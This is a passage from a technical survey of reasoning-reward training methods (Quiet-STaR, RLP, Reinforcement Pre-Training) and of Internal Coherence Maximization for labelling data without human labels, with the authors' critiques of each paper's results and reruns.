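Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, the mathematical web pages that Rho-1 also used, and separately on C4, a more general collection. They then tested it on school word problems and everyday questions without any worked examples. The model had to answer immediately, with only its silent thoughts to help, which is why the scores on GSM8K are so low:

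| | GSM8K (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1 | 42.6 |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |

Neither collection was designed for these tests. Training with longer thoughts gave larger gains, a pattern the extra web text alone can't explain. Silent thoughts also helped when the model could write out its reasoning. On 128 GSM8K problems, they raised the accuracy of a majority vote over eight written solutions from 40.6% to 47.7%, a difference of only nine problems.

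Many of the method's details seem to matter less than the basic idea. Comparing each thought with the average thought, instead of with no thought, added about 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3 on CommonsenseQA. Scoring more than one token ahead added 0.3 and 3.1 points, and scoring more than two added nothing further.

The thoughts barely changed the model's average loss on web text, because most tokens are either already easy to predict or impossible to work out. The improvement came mostly on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In several runs, accuracy on the two tests rose at first as prediction improved, then declined later in training. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that the role of the thoughts drifted because nothing in the training was tied to the tests.

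*Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong et al., 2025), from a different group, reran the method on Mistral 7B and got similar results. Accuracy rose from 4.9% to 9.8% on GSM8K and from 35.4% to 45.3% on CommonsenseQA after 100 training steps on about 200,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of two novels. A model can't learn much mathematics from so little text, so the training probably helped it use what it already knew.

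### What an ideal predictor would gain

Zelikman and colleagues remark that thoughts would not help a model that already predicted text perfectly. The model produces a thought from the preceding text alone, so the thought adds no information about the next word beyond what that text already contains. Toolformer's calendar, by contrast, can supply a date that isn't in the text.

A thought adds computation. The text "1,287 divided by 9 is" fully determines the next number, but a model may be unable to work it out in a single pass through its network. Writing out the steps can get it to 143. No amount of thinking will help it predict the number after "my phone number is". Thoughts can therefore earn a reward only where the model predicts worse than the preceding text allows, and the reward should shrink as the model improves.

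This also suggests that a model might eventually do without the thoughts, if it could learn to do the same computation internally. There is a practical reason to want this. With 16-token thoughts, Mistral 7B took 52.7 seconds to write 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds normally. Huang and colleagues shortened the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8. Finally they trained a version with no thoughts, in which the reward compared its loss on each true token with the loss of the version that still used them. The figures are average accuracies on four tests:

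| | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| Quiet-STaR, 16-token thoughts | 39.2 | 57.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 8-token thoughts | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | 41.0 | 54.4 |

Without any thoughts, and at the original speed, Mistral gained more than it had from Quiet-STaR, and Qwen kept about two thirds of its gain. The final models also trained for more steps, which may explain part of this. Still, it seems the network can learn to do much of what the thoughts did for these tests without writing anything down.

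### RLP's reward

NVIDIA's version of the idea uses far fewer thoughts and makes them much longer. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, pick one random position in each document and have the model write 16 thoughts there, each up to 2,048 tokens long. There is no mixing head and no ordinary training on the text. For a thought $c$ and true next token $x$, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{text so far}, c) - \log \bar p_\phi(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

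Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, which generates the thought and predicts the token with it, and $\bar p_\phi$ is a slowly updated copy that predicts the token without a thought. The reward is the reduction in loss on that single token, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues also describe as an information gain.

One example is a news story about a school ornament competition, which breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model's thought suggested that the next sentence would add a detail, such as what the classes receive. Suppose the next word is "receive", and the thought raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward is then log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69.

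But the story could reasonably have continued in other ways, and then the same thought would have earned a different reward. Let $p^*$ be the true probability of each continuation. With invented figures:

| Next word | True probability | Copy without thought | Model with thought | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receive | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| be | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| visit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 |

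The average reward, weighted by the true probabilities, is 0.199. To see what this number means, define the *cross-entropy* of a prediction $q$ as its average loss when the next word really follows $p^*$:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, q) = -\sum_x p^*(x) \log q(x)$$

Then the average reward of a thought is

$$\sum_x p^*(x)\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid c) - \log \bar p_\phi(x)\big] = \text{CE}(p^*, \bar p_\phi) - \text{CE}(p^*, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c))$$

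because the two halves of the sum are the two cross-entropies with their signs reversed. In the table they are 1.2535 without the thought and 1.0549 with it, and the difference is again 0.199. The step relies on the model writing the thought before it has access to the next word. Otherwise the thought could simply contain the word, which is the kind of leak Toolformer's filter had to guard against.

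The lowest possible cross-entropy is that of $p^*$ itself, which is 1.0297 here. The identity therefore implies that a thought at this position could earn at most 0.224 on average, or at most zero if the copy already matched $p^*$.

### The lagging copy

After each training step, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall further behind, so the model would be rewarded just for having improved since the start. A copy with no lag would follow the model so closely that the difference would shrink towards zero, which they say would encourage degenerate strategies. Across the four update speeds they tried, the average score varied only between 38.8 and 39.5, compared with 34.0 for the untrained model.

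The speed may matter so little because RLP compares each thought's reward with the average of the 16 at that position, so the copy's prediction cancels out, as the score without a thought does in RLPR. In the published update rule, the copy therefore has no effect on what the model learns, whether it lags, freezes or keeps up. Its prediction can show whether the thoughts help, but the training signal is the same as in Quiet-STaR, where the log-probability of the true text after each thought is compared with the average across thoughts.

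For example, the paper describes four thoughts that all make the true token less likely, with rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The last reward is above the average of −0.55, so training makes that thought more likely even though it worsens the prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that moving probability from worse thoughts to better ones still raises the expected reward. That is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that any thought becomes better than none, and RLP doesn't floor rewards at zero as RLPR does.

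### RLP against continued pretraining

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web material. The main comparison was the same model after ordinary training on the same tokens. All versions then went through identical post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers:

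| | Base | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Mathematics | 29.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Science | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Overall after post-training | 39.34 | 39.90 | 42.51 |

(The mathematics row gives the plain average of the five mathematics scores. The paper's own averages divide the sum of five scores by six, which lowers each overall figure by about two points but hardly affects the gaps between them.)

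In mathematics, ordinary training achieved most of what RLP did. The difference in the overall score comes mainly from science, where ordinary training made the model worse. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 50.1 to 42.0 with ordinary training but rose to 56.1 with RLP. Part of RLP's lead may therefore come from doing less damage. Post-training cut the lead from 5.2 points to 2.6, but RLP stayed ahead in both subjects.

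This comparison gave both methods the same text but not the same amount of computation, since RLP also writes 16 long thoughts per document. A separate test addressed that. It used Nemotron-CrossThink, a set of questions and answers with reasoning, and a slightly different set of benchmarks:

| Training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.19 |
| Continued pretraining | 170 million | 35.01 |
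| Continued pretraining | 6 billion | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36 |

The 6 billion tokens are meant to match RLP's total computation. That looks fair, since RLP ran for 200 steps of 512 documents and so generated at most 3.4 billion tokens of thoughts. RLP still finished 5.3 points ahead. This is the strongest result in the paper, although the text already contained explicit reasoning. For ordinary prose, the most relevant scores are 41.7 after RLP on academic papers and 41.6 after RLP on textbooks. Both are higher than the 38.04 from continued pretraining, but that model had trained on different text.

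Those 200 steps rewarded only about 100,000 tokens, one per document. As with Quiet-STaR, that is too few to teach many facts. The effect of thought length points to what the model may have learned instead:

| Maximum length of a thought (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.03 |
| 64 | 11.50 |
| 512 | 24.65 |
| 1,024 | 38.89 |
| 2,048 | 42.17 |
| 4,096 | 42.21 |

When thoughts were limited to 512 tokens or fewer, RLP made the model much worse. Probably the model learned to think briefly, even on test questions that need longer reasoning, and with a higher limit it learned to think at length. If so, a good part of RLP's gain comes from learning to reason at length before answering. Post-training also teaches this, which would explain why RLP's lead shrinks after post-training.

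### A larger model, with exceptions

The biggest gain was for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a version that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP to another 250 million. They compared it with the version that had continued ordinary training to 20 trillion. In the table, "sampled" scores average four randomly drawn answers, and the MMLU and first MMLU-Pro rows take the most likely token at each step:

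| | Base | RLP | Base, post-trained | RLP, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 42.81 | 61.32 | 65.31 | 68.09 |
| MMLU | 54.12 | 78.76 | 73.55 | 78.17 |
| MATH500 | 79.95 | 78.68 | 83.47 | 87.05 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 70.63 | 57.19 | 62.19 | 75.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | 24.16 | 53.13 | 61.78 | 67.38 |
| MMLU-Pro, sampled | 27.13 | 55.76 | 73.21 | 66.96 |
| GPQA, sampled (graduate science) | 22.47 | 48.86 | 52.15 | 49.62 |

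An 18.5-point gain from 250 million tokens is remarkable, but post-training reduced the lead to 2.8 points. Without RLP, the base model's MMLU score rose by 19 points in post-training, which means the base model already had much of that knowledge but its test answers didn't reflect it. RLP seems to have fixed this before post-training.

Before post-training, RLP lowered the AMC23 score by more than 13 points and the MATH500 score slightly. After post-training, RLP led on both, but it trailed on MMLU-Pro and GPQA when answers were sampled, and on the sampled science average by 64.83 to 66.86. On MMLU-Pro, RLP was 6.3 points behind with sampling but 5.6 points ahead when the model always chose the most likely token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the gains consistent, which fits the overall averages better than the individual tests.

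RLP also raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 60.66 to 65.00. On a much earlier version of the Nemotron model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 29.6% to 81.4%. That run was not compared with continued pretraining, and other rewards can also work early in pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with known answers improved a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining.

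### Right-or-wrong rewards for the next token

A few months before RLP, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewarded thoughts more simply. The model reasons about the next token and then states a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends, and 0 otherwise. A small model first selects the positions where the next token is uncertain, since reasoning about the easy ones would waste computation.

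The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, but reasoning first made its predictions much worse. On moderately uncertain tokens in mathematical text, it was right 41.6% of the time when it predicted directly and 3.3% when it reasoned first. Dong and colleagues' training raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Most of that gain made up for the initial drop, and the result was 3.5 points better than the starting model's direct predictions. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop from reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B, from 47.5% to 10.7%.

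The training carried over somewhat to other tasks. With reasoning, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. After a further round of reinforcement learning on 256 checkable problems, it scored 58.3% on similar problems, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same round. Ordinary training on the same mathematical text cut this model's score from 51.2% to 10.7% before that final round.

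A reward for exactly matching the true token equals, on average, the probability the model assigns to that token, as with VeriFree's reference answers. RLP uses the logarithm of that probability, and on ordinary text this choice changes what the model should learn. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the phrase "we can go over some" could continue with "steps", "examples" or "methods". Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under the exact-match reward, a model that always predicts "steps" earns 0.5 on average, while one that predicts each word as often as it occurs earns 0.38, so the reward favors always predicting the most common word.

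With the log-probability as the reward, predicting the true proportions gives the highest possible average, −1.03. Putting 98% on "steps" and 1% on each of the others would average −2.31. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that pretraining already uses the log-probability as its criterion.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who developed RLP, compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the same text, RLP averaged 43.35 and the right-or-wrong reward averaged 41.69, even though the right-or-wrong reward was applied to many more tokens per document. When both rewards were applied to the same number of tokens, RLP averaged 42.86 and the right-or-wrong reward 35.68. The comparison started from a model without reasoning training. Such a model may rarely state a correct prediction, so a right-or-wrong reward would give it little to learn from.

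### A book's next chapter

The target can also be much longer than a token. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, wanted a model to plan fiction, where there is no correct answer and good labelled examples are expensive. They collected 30 recent books. For each chapter, the model reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measures how much the plan lowers the perplexity of the chapter the author actually wrote:

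$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right)$$

A plan's reward is 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is below 1%, 0.9 if it is below 2%, and 1 if it is 2% or more. These percentages are small, but perplexity is a per-token average, so a 2% fall lowers the loss by 0.02 per token, or about 60 in total over a chapter of 3,000 tokens. Before training, the average plan made the chapter 0.06% harder to predict.

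In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the thoughts disappeared when the reference answers were long, because the model could learn the answers directly. Here the frozen copy learns nothing and an empty plan earns no reward, so the model can earn reward only by writing a plan that helps. That probably makes the method better suited to long texts.

Gurung and Lapata tested whether lower perplexity meant better stories by having the frozen model write new chapters from the plans and asking people to compare them in pairs. The judges preferred the chapters from trained plans on almost every criterion, most clearly for science fiction and fantasy. The test chapters came from only four books, but this is direct evidence that a reward for predicting an author's text can improve writing that doesn't copy it.

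A follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), lets the model replace some of its written reasoning with internal vectors. On chapter planning and plot-hole detection, this cut the length of the final reasoning by 77–92% and kept 69–96% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Like Fast Quiet-STaR, it suggests that a model can do without much of its written reasoning once it has learned from it.

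### Later use and cost

LoopRPT adapts RLP's reward to looped models, which write no thoughts but pass their internal state through the same layers several times before predicting a token. The reward for each pass is the log-probability it assigns to the true token, minus the log-probability assigned by a slowly updated copy of the model, with a penalty for using more passes. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 38.1% on the hardest tokens and from 81.8% to 85.4% on GSM8K. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest tokens rose by only about one point. The method also keeps an ordinary prediction loss, so these gains can't be attributed to the reward alone.

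The word "pretraining" in the names of these methods slightly overstates their scale, because the compute they need limits how much text they can cover. RLP's published runs used between 170 million and 10 billion tokens, whereas the Nemotron model was trained on 20 trillion in ordinary pretraining. Even with one rewarded position per document, each step took 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Rewarding every position in a 2,048-token document, with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens at each position, would require generating up to 67 million tokens.

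### Whether one continuation can judge a thought

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, argue that predicting ordinary text is a weak proxy for sound reasoning, because a passage can continue in many valid ways and the training data contains only one of them. They prefer rewards from problems with definite, checkable answers, such as those in mathematics.

The objection combines two problems, and RLP's identity resolves only one of them. In the ornament example, a helpful thought earned a negative reward half the time, because the story might have continued with "be" or "visit". Averaged over many documents, though, the reward reflects how well the thought predicts the full range of continuations. Multiple valid continuations therefore make a log-probability reward noisy but don't bias it. A right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, is biased toward the most common continuation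 even on average.

The other problem is that the most likely continuation may be false. If a forum post is about to claim that 0.999… is less than 1, a thought that reproduces this common mistake will predict the post better, and so earn more reward, than one that works out the correct answer. Averaging doesn't remove this problem, because the reward measures how well a thought predicts what people write. The ornament thought is a mild case, since it relies on knowing how news stories usually go, and no reasoning about the competition would have done better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 of the model's thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant, but this doesn't show that the reasoning was valid.

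Their better reply is that the trained models improved on tests with objective answers, including against a baseline with similar computation. If the reward had mainly taught plausible nonsense, mathematics and science scores should not have risen together. Good reasoning and good prediction therefore probably overlap a great deal in textbooks, papers and worked solutions. This is weaker evidence about text where they don't overlap, and the experiments did not compare RLP with using the same computation on checkable problems. Tan and colleagues concede that these methods can be an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning, which is consistent with RLP's lead narrowing but not disappearing after post-training.

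## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels the model can predict from one another

STaR needs reference answers, and RLP needs the next word of a real page. Some datasets have neither, such as pairs of chatbot replies to be compared for helpfulness, or solutions to problems that nobody available can check. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed labelling such a dataset without human labels, by finding the set of labels in which a pretrained model can best predict each label from all the others. They reason that a pretrained model already has concepts like truth and helpfulness, so training only has to bring out, or "elicit", the right one. They mainly intend the method for future models whose work people can't judge.

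### Scoring a whole set of labels

The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), turns every task into claims that are true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "reply A is more helpful than reply B". To score the label $y_i$ of claim $x_i$, a program puts all the other claims in the prompt with their current labels, adds $x_i$ at the end, and reads off the probability the model gives to $y_i$. *Mutual predictability* is the sum of the log-probabilities:

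$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims})$$

This score is the model's total loss on the labels with its sign reversed. The claims come from outside text, but the search assigns the labels, so it can lower the loss by changing them. Older pseudo-labelling methods score each label separately by the classifier's confidence in it, whereas ICM scores the whole set together. A set scores well if all its labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from examples.

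Unfortunately, "always True" is such a rule, and a very easy one. After fifty claims labelled "True", a model will give "True" a high probability on the fifty-first, almost whatever the claim is. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a count of contradictions:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $I(D)$ is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, with each pair counted in both orders. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct, or if one ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

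Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) had published much the same idea two months earlier in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. They maximize the joint probability of the labels, predicting each label from the ones before it, and average over random orderings. (*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians use as an easier-to-compute substitute for a joint probability.) Across 13 language tasks, their fine-tuning method raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 23 points, and on six of the tasks it matched fine-tuning with true labels. They ran into the same "always True" solution and discouraged it with a bonus that is largest when all labels are equally common. This bonus suits a balanced dataset but would presumably do harm if 99% of the claims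 were true.

### A search over four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. With invented probabilities and $\alpha = 50$, some of the possible labellings score as follows:

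| Labels of claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the rest | $\alpha P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row is the correct labelling with every label flipped. It is just as consistent as the first row, and its labels are nearly as easy to predict from one another. It scores lower only because the model has learned something about what "harmless" means.

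The last row still has the highest score because a penalty of 4 is too small when $\alpha$ is 50. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximizing $U$ left many contradictions in practice. They added a repair step that takes a contradictory pair, tries every consistent way to label it, and keeps the labeling with the highest score. So the repair step probably does more than the penalty to rule out "always False".

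The search normally starts from eight random labels, but in this example it starts from one, which incorrectly marks claim 1 as "True". The model gives this label a probability of 0.3, so the score is −60.2.

The program labels claim 2 next because it tends to pick claims related to those it has already labelled. The model predicts "True", which contradicts the label of claim 1, so the repair step tries both consistent options. If each label has a probability of 0.5 under "True, False" and 0.8 under "False, True", the scores are −69.3 and −22.3. The program keeps the second option, which changes claim 1's bad starting label to "False".

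Claim 4 then gets "True". If all three labels now have a probability of 0.87, the score rises to −20.9. Finally, claim 3 gets "False", which brings all four probabilities to 0.9. The score falls slightly to −21.1, even though the label is right, because each new label adds its own loss to the total.

When a new label lowers the score, the change $\Delta$ is negative, and the program accepts the label with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$. The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly. At this point it would be about 4.8, so the last label has a 96% chance of acceptance. A label that lowers the score by 5 would have a 61% chance at the start of a search and less than 1% after 6,000 steps. This technique, simulated annealing, allows some drops in the score early on so that the search doesn't get stuck. Wen and colleagues report that ICM needs two to four steps per claim on average.

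The consistency rules matter more on some datasets than on others. Removing them made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two replies, the search without the rules almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

### Matching true labels

To test the labels, Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,600 of them per task and measured accuracy on held-out claims. They compared ICM's labels with the benchmark's own and with labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model that had itself learned from a lot of human feedback:

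| Task | Benchmark labels (%) | ICM labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification (is this solution correct?) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Author gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Before training, the Llama models scored 48%, 60% and 50% on the first three tasks, which is close to chance. In Alpaca, each training label is one person's opinion of a pair, while each test label is the majority vote of four people, so the training labels that ICM beat were rather noisy.

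The gender task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. Wen and colleagues chose it because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, so a model trained on human labels would learn from many wrong labels. ICM reached 80%, about the same as with the true labels.

The paper also tests ICM on a task it should fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with the idea of a good poem. ICM can only bring out a concept that is *salient*, meaning one the model readily associates with the task.

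The researchers were "initially very skeptical" of their results, which seemed suspiciously close to those from training on real labels. They copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings with different code on another model.

### An assistant without preference labels

In the most ambitious experiment, a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

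The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were particularly good. The judge, the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus, comes from the same company and a related model, so it may share some of the preferences behind the unsupervised labels.

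The unsupervised reward model was less accurate than the human-supervised one on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The difference came largely from two hard test sets, on which most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. In its original post on ICM, Anthropic reported the opposite order for a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the unsupervised assistant and its reward model both beat their human-supervised counterparts. So good human labels seem to have taught the stronger model something it could not learn from its own labels.

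### Simple methods that come close

ICM has several components, of which the search for mutually predictable labels takes the most compute. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested some of the components that need less compute, without the search, on the same datasets.

The simplest was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This sounds useless, but it shows the model what kind of claim to expect and how to answer. Another was bootstrapping, with the labels from one round as examples in the next round's prompt. The third was to enforce consistency. For a mathematics problem with several proposed solutions, the program marks the one with the most confident "True" as correct, along with any that reach the same answer, and marks the rest as wrong. The table gives the share of the gap between no help and true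 labels that each method closed, as a range over the datasets:

| Method | With examples in the prompt | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, using a single example with a random label came within a point of using true labels. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61%, while true labels reached about 68%, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of the gap. Choosing only the most confident labels for the next round added little.

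These results show that matching true labels on these benchmarks is easier than it looked, not that ICM fails. The version of ICM used for the Claude assistant is also closer to bootstrapping than its name suggests. Production examples are too long to fit together in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues had the model label everything, fine-tuned it on all but one portion of the labels, had it relabel that portion, removed contradictions and repeated. This version doesn't accept or reject labels by their effect on the total score.

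The gender result also looks less impressive after the rerun. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original. They measured about 78% with true labels, which leaves only about three points for any method to gain. Part of the difference from the original may come from a stray space at the end of its prompts. Llama models normally attach a space to the start of the next word, so when a prompt already ends in a space, the model is more likely to continue with a number. After "The capital of France is" with an extra space, the model continued with a distance in kilometers.

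On TruthfulQA, they found that some information about the true labels had leaked in through the consistency rule. The dataset lists several answers to each question, and the rule required two of them to have the same label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. Under the rule, all four must get the same label, so if the model correctly labels London false because it hosts the British government, Saint Petersburg must be labeled false too. Writing the rule required the true labels, so ICM's 90.9% on this dataset isn't strictly unsupervised, even though the program wasn't given those labels.

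### More data, and a rerun that collapsed

Wen and colleagues used only a small part of the GSM8K and Alpaca data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with true labels rose by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling the data once, instead of relabelling it during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help.

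They explain this by saying that a small training run mainly brings out knowledge the model already has, while a large one adds new knowledge. Training on a model's own labels can bring out existing knowledge but can't add much. They didn't test ICM itself at this size, so it might do better, though it's hard to see where the extra information would come from.

They tried to rerun ICM on small datasets, using the original code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 claims. On gender, it reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at its best point would require true labels to identify that point. The published results may well be right, but the method is evidently fragile.

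The method is also slow. Each step recomputes the probability of every label collected so far, so the computation grows with the square of the number of claims. For 256 claims, that means at least 33,000 passes through the model, each with a long prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

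### Does coherence matter?

There is some good evidence that it does. Wen and colleagues altered ICM's labels at random while keeping the share of correct ones the same, and the altered labels always worked much worse as examples. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) repeated this comparison with people's opinions. They had ICM guess how most people in a given country, or supporters of a given American party, would answer survey questions, then used the guesses as examples for predicting answers to other questions. (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to three sets of moral judgements.)

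ICM's guesses worked as well as the real survey answers, with 71.7% against 71.2% for countries and 81.9% against 81.0% for parties. Scrambled guesses that were equally accurate did about eight points worse on both, and for countries they were no better than having no examples.

The likely explanation is that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern. If the model thinks a country is slightly more conservative than it is, its wrong guesses will still be consistent with its right ones, and a reader can work out a rule from them. Random mistakes make the rule harder to work out because they follow no pattern.

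This is stronger evidence for coherent labels than for ICM's search. Bootstrapping, in which the model predicts new labels from old ones, also tends to make labels predictable from one another, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. Neither group compared ICM's labels with bootstrapped labels of the same accuracy, a comparison that would show whether the search is worth running.

Mahbub and colleagues also found that the method made a 7-billion-parameter model worse on three of their four datasets and brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia. For Nigeria, they asked for the real answer to the question whose label was hardest to predict from the rest, held that label fixed, and ran the search again. With one such answer in each of four data splits, accuracy rose by about 33 points, to 70%. Asking about a random question instead gave 42%. The gain is large for so little human effort,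 but it comes from a single random seed. If one answer can change accuracy that much, the search must have been choosing among very different labellings with similar scores.

### When another feature is more salient than truth

The sun poems test a concept that the model would never apply on its own. The problem is more worrying when the model has learned the intended concept but another is more prominent. For example, a model might have learned both what is true and what people believe. Labels based on popular belief could be as easy to predict from one another as true labels, and the score would then not favor the true ones.

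In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this. They used bootstrapping with examples in the prompt as a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute. They also tested *probes*, which are methods for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. Some used no labels, and one was trained on labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks.

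In one test, each GSM8K problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt added a professor's opinion of what the answer was. The professor agreed with one of the two solutions at random, so the opinion didn't indicate which was correct, but it still lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks to one solution lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Accuracy therefore fell more when the irrelevant feature stood out more, as an expert's opinion does.

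The LIAR dataset contains political statements, each labeled for factual accuracy by fact-checkers and for whether it leans left or right. The two sets of labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's labels matched it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than truth. The prompt's wording is the only indication of which concept an unsupervised method should label, and here it wasn't enough. Bootstrapping did better on a set of news comments. When the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, bootstrapping was the only method that didn't label the comments mostly by toxicity.

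### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

The benchmarks in the original paper had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, but real data is often unbalanced. Someone looking for malicious code, for instance, will have many harmless programs and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance with sequences of computer commands, and measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

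When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers never used this unbalanced data, so it could reach 0.87 with the larger Llama model, though it reached only 0.67 with the smaller one. On GSM8K, however, two kinds of unsupervised probe did at least as well as with balanced data when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

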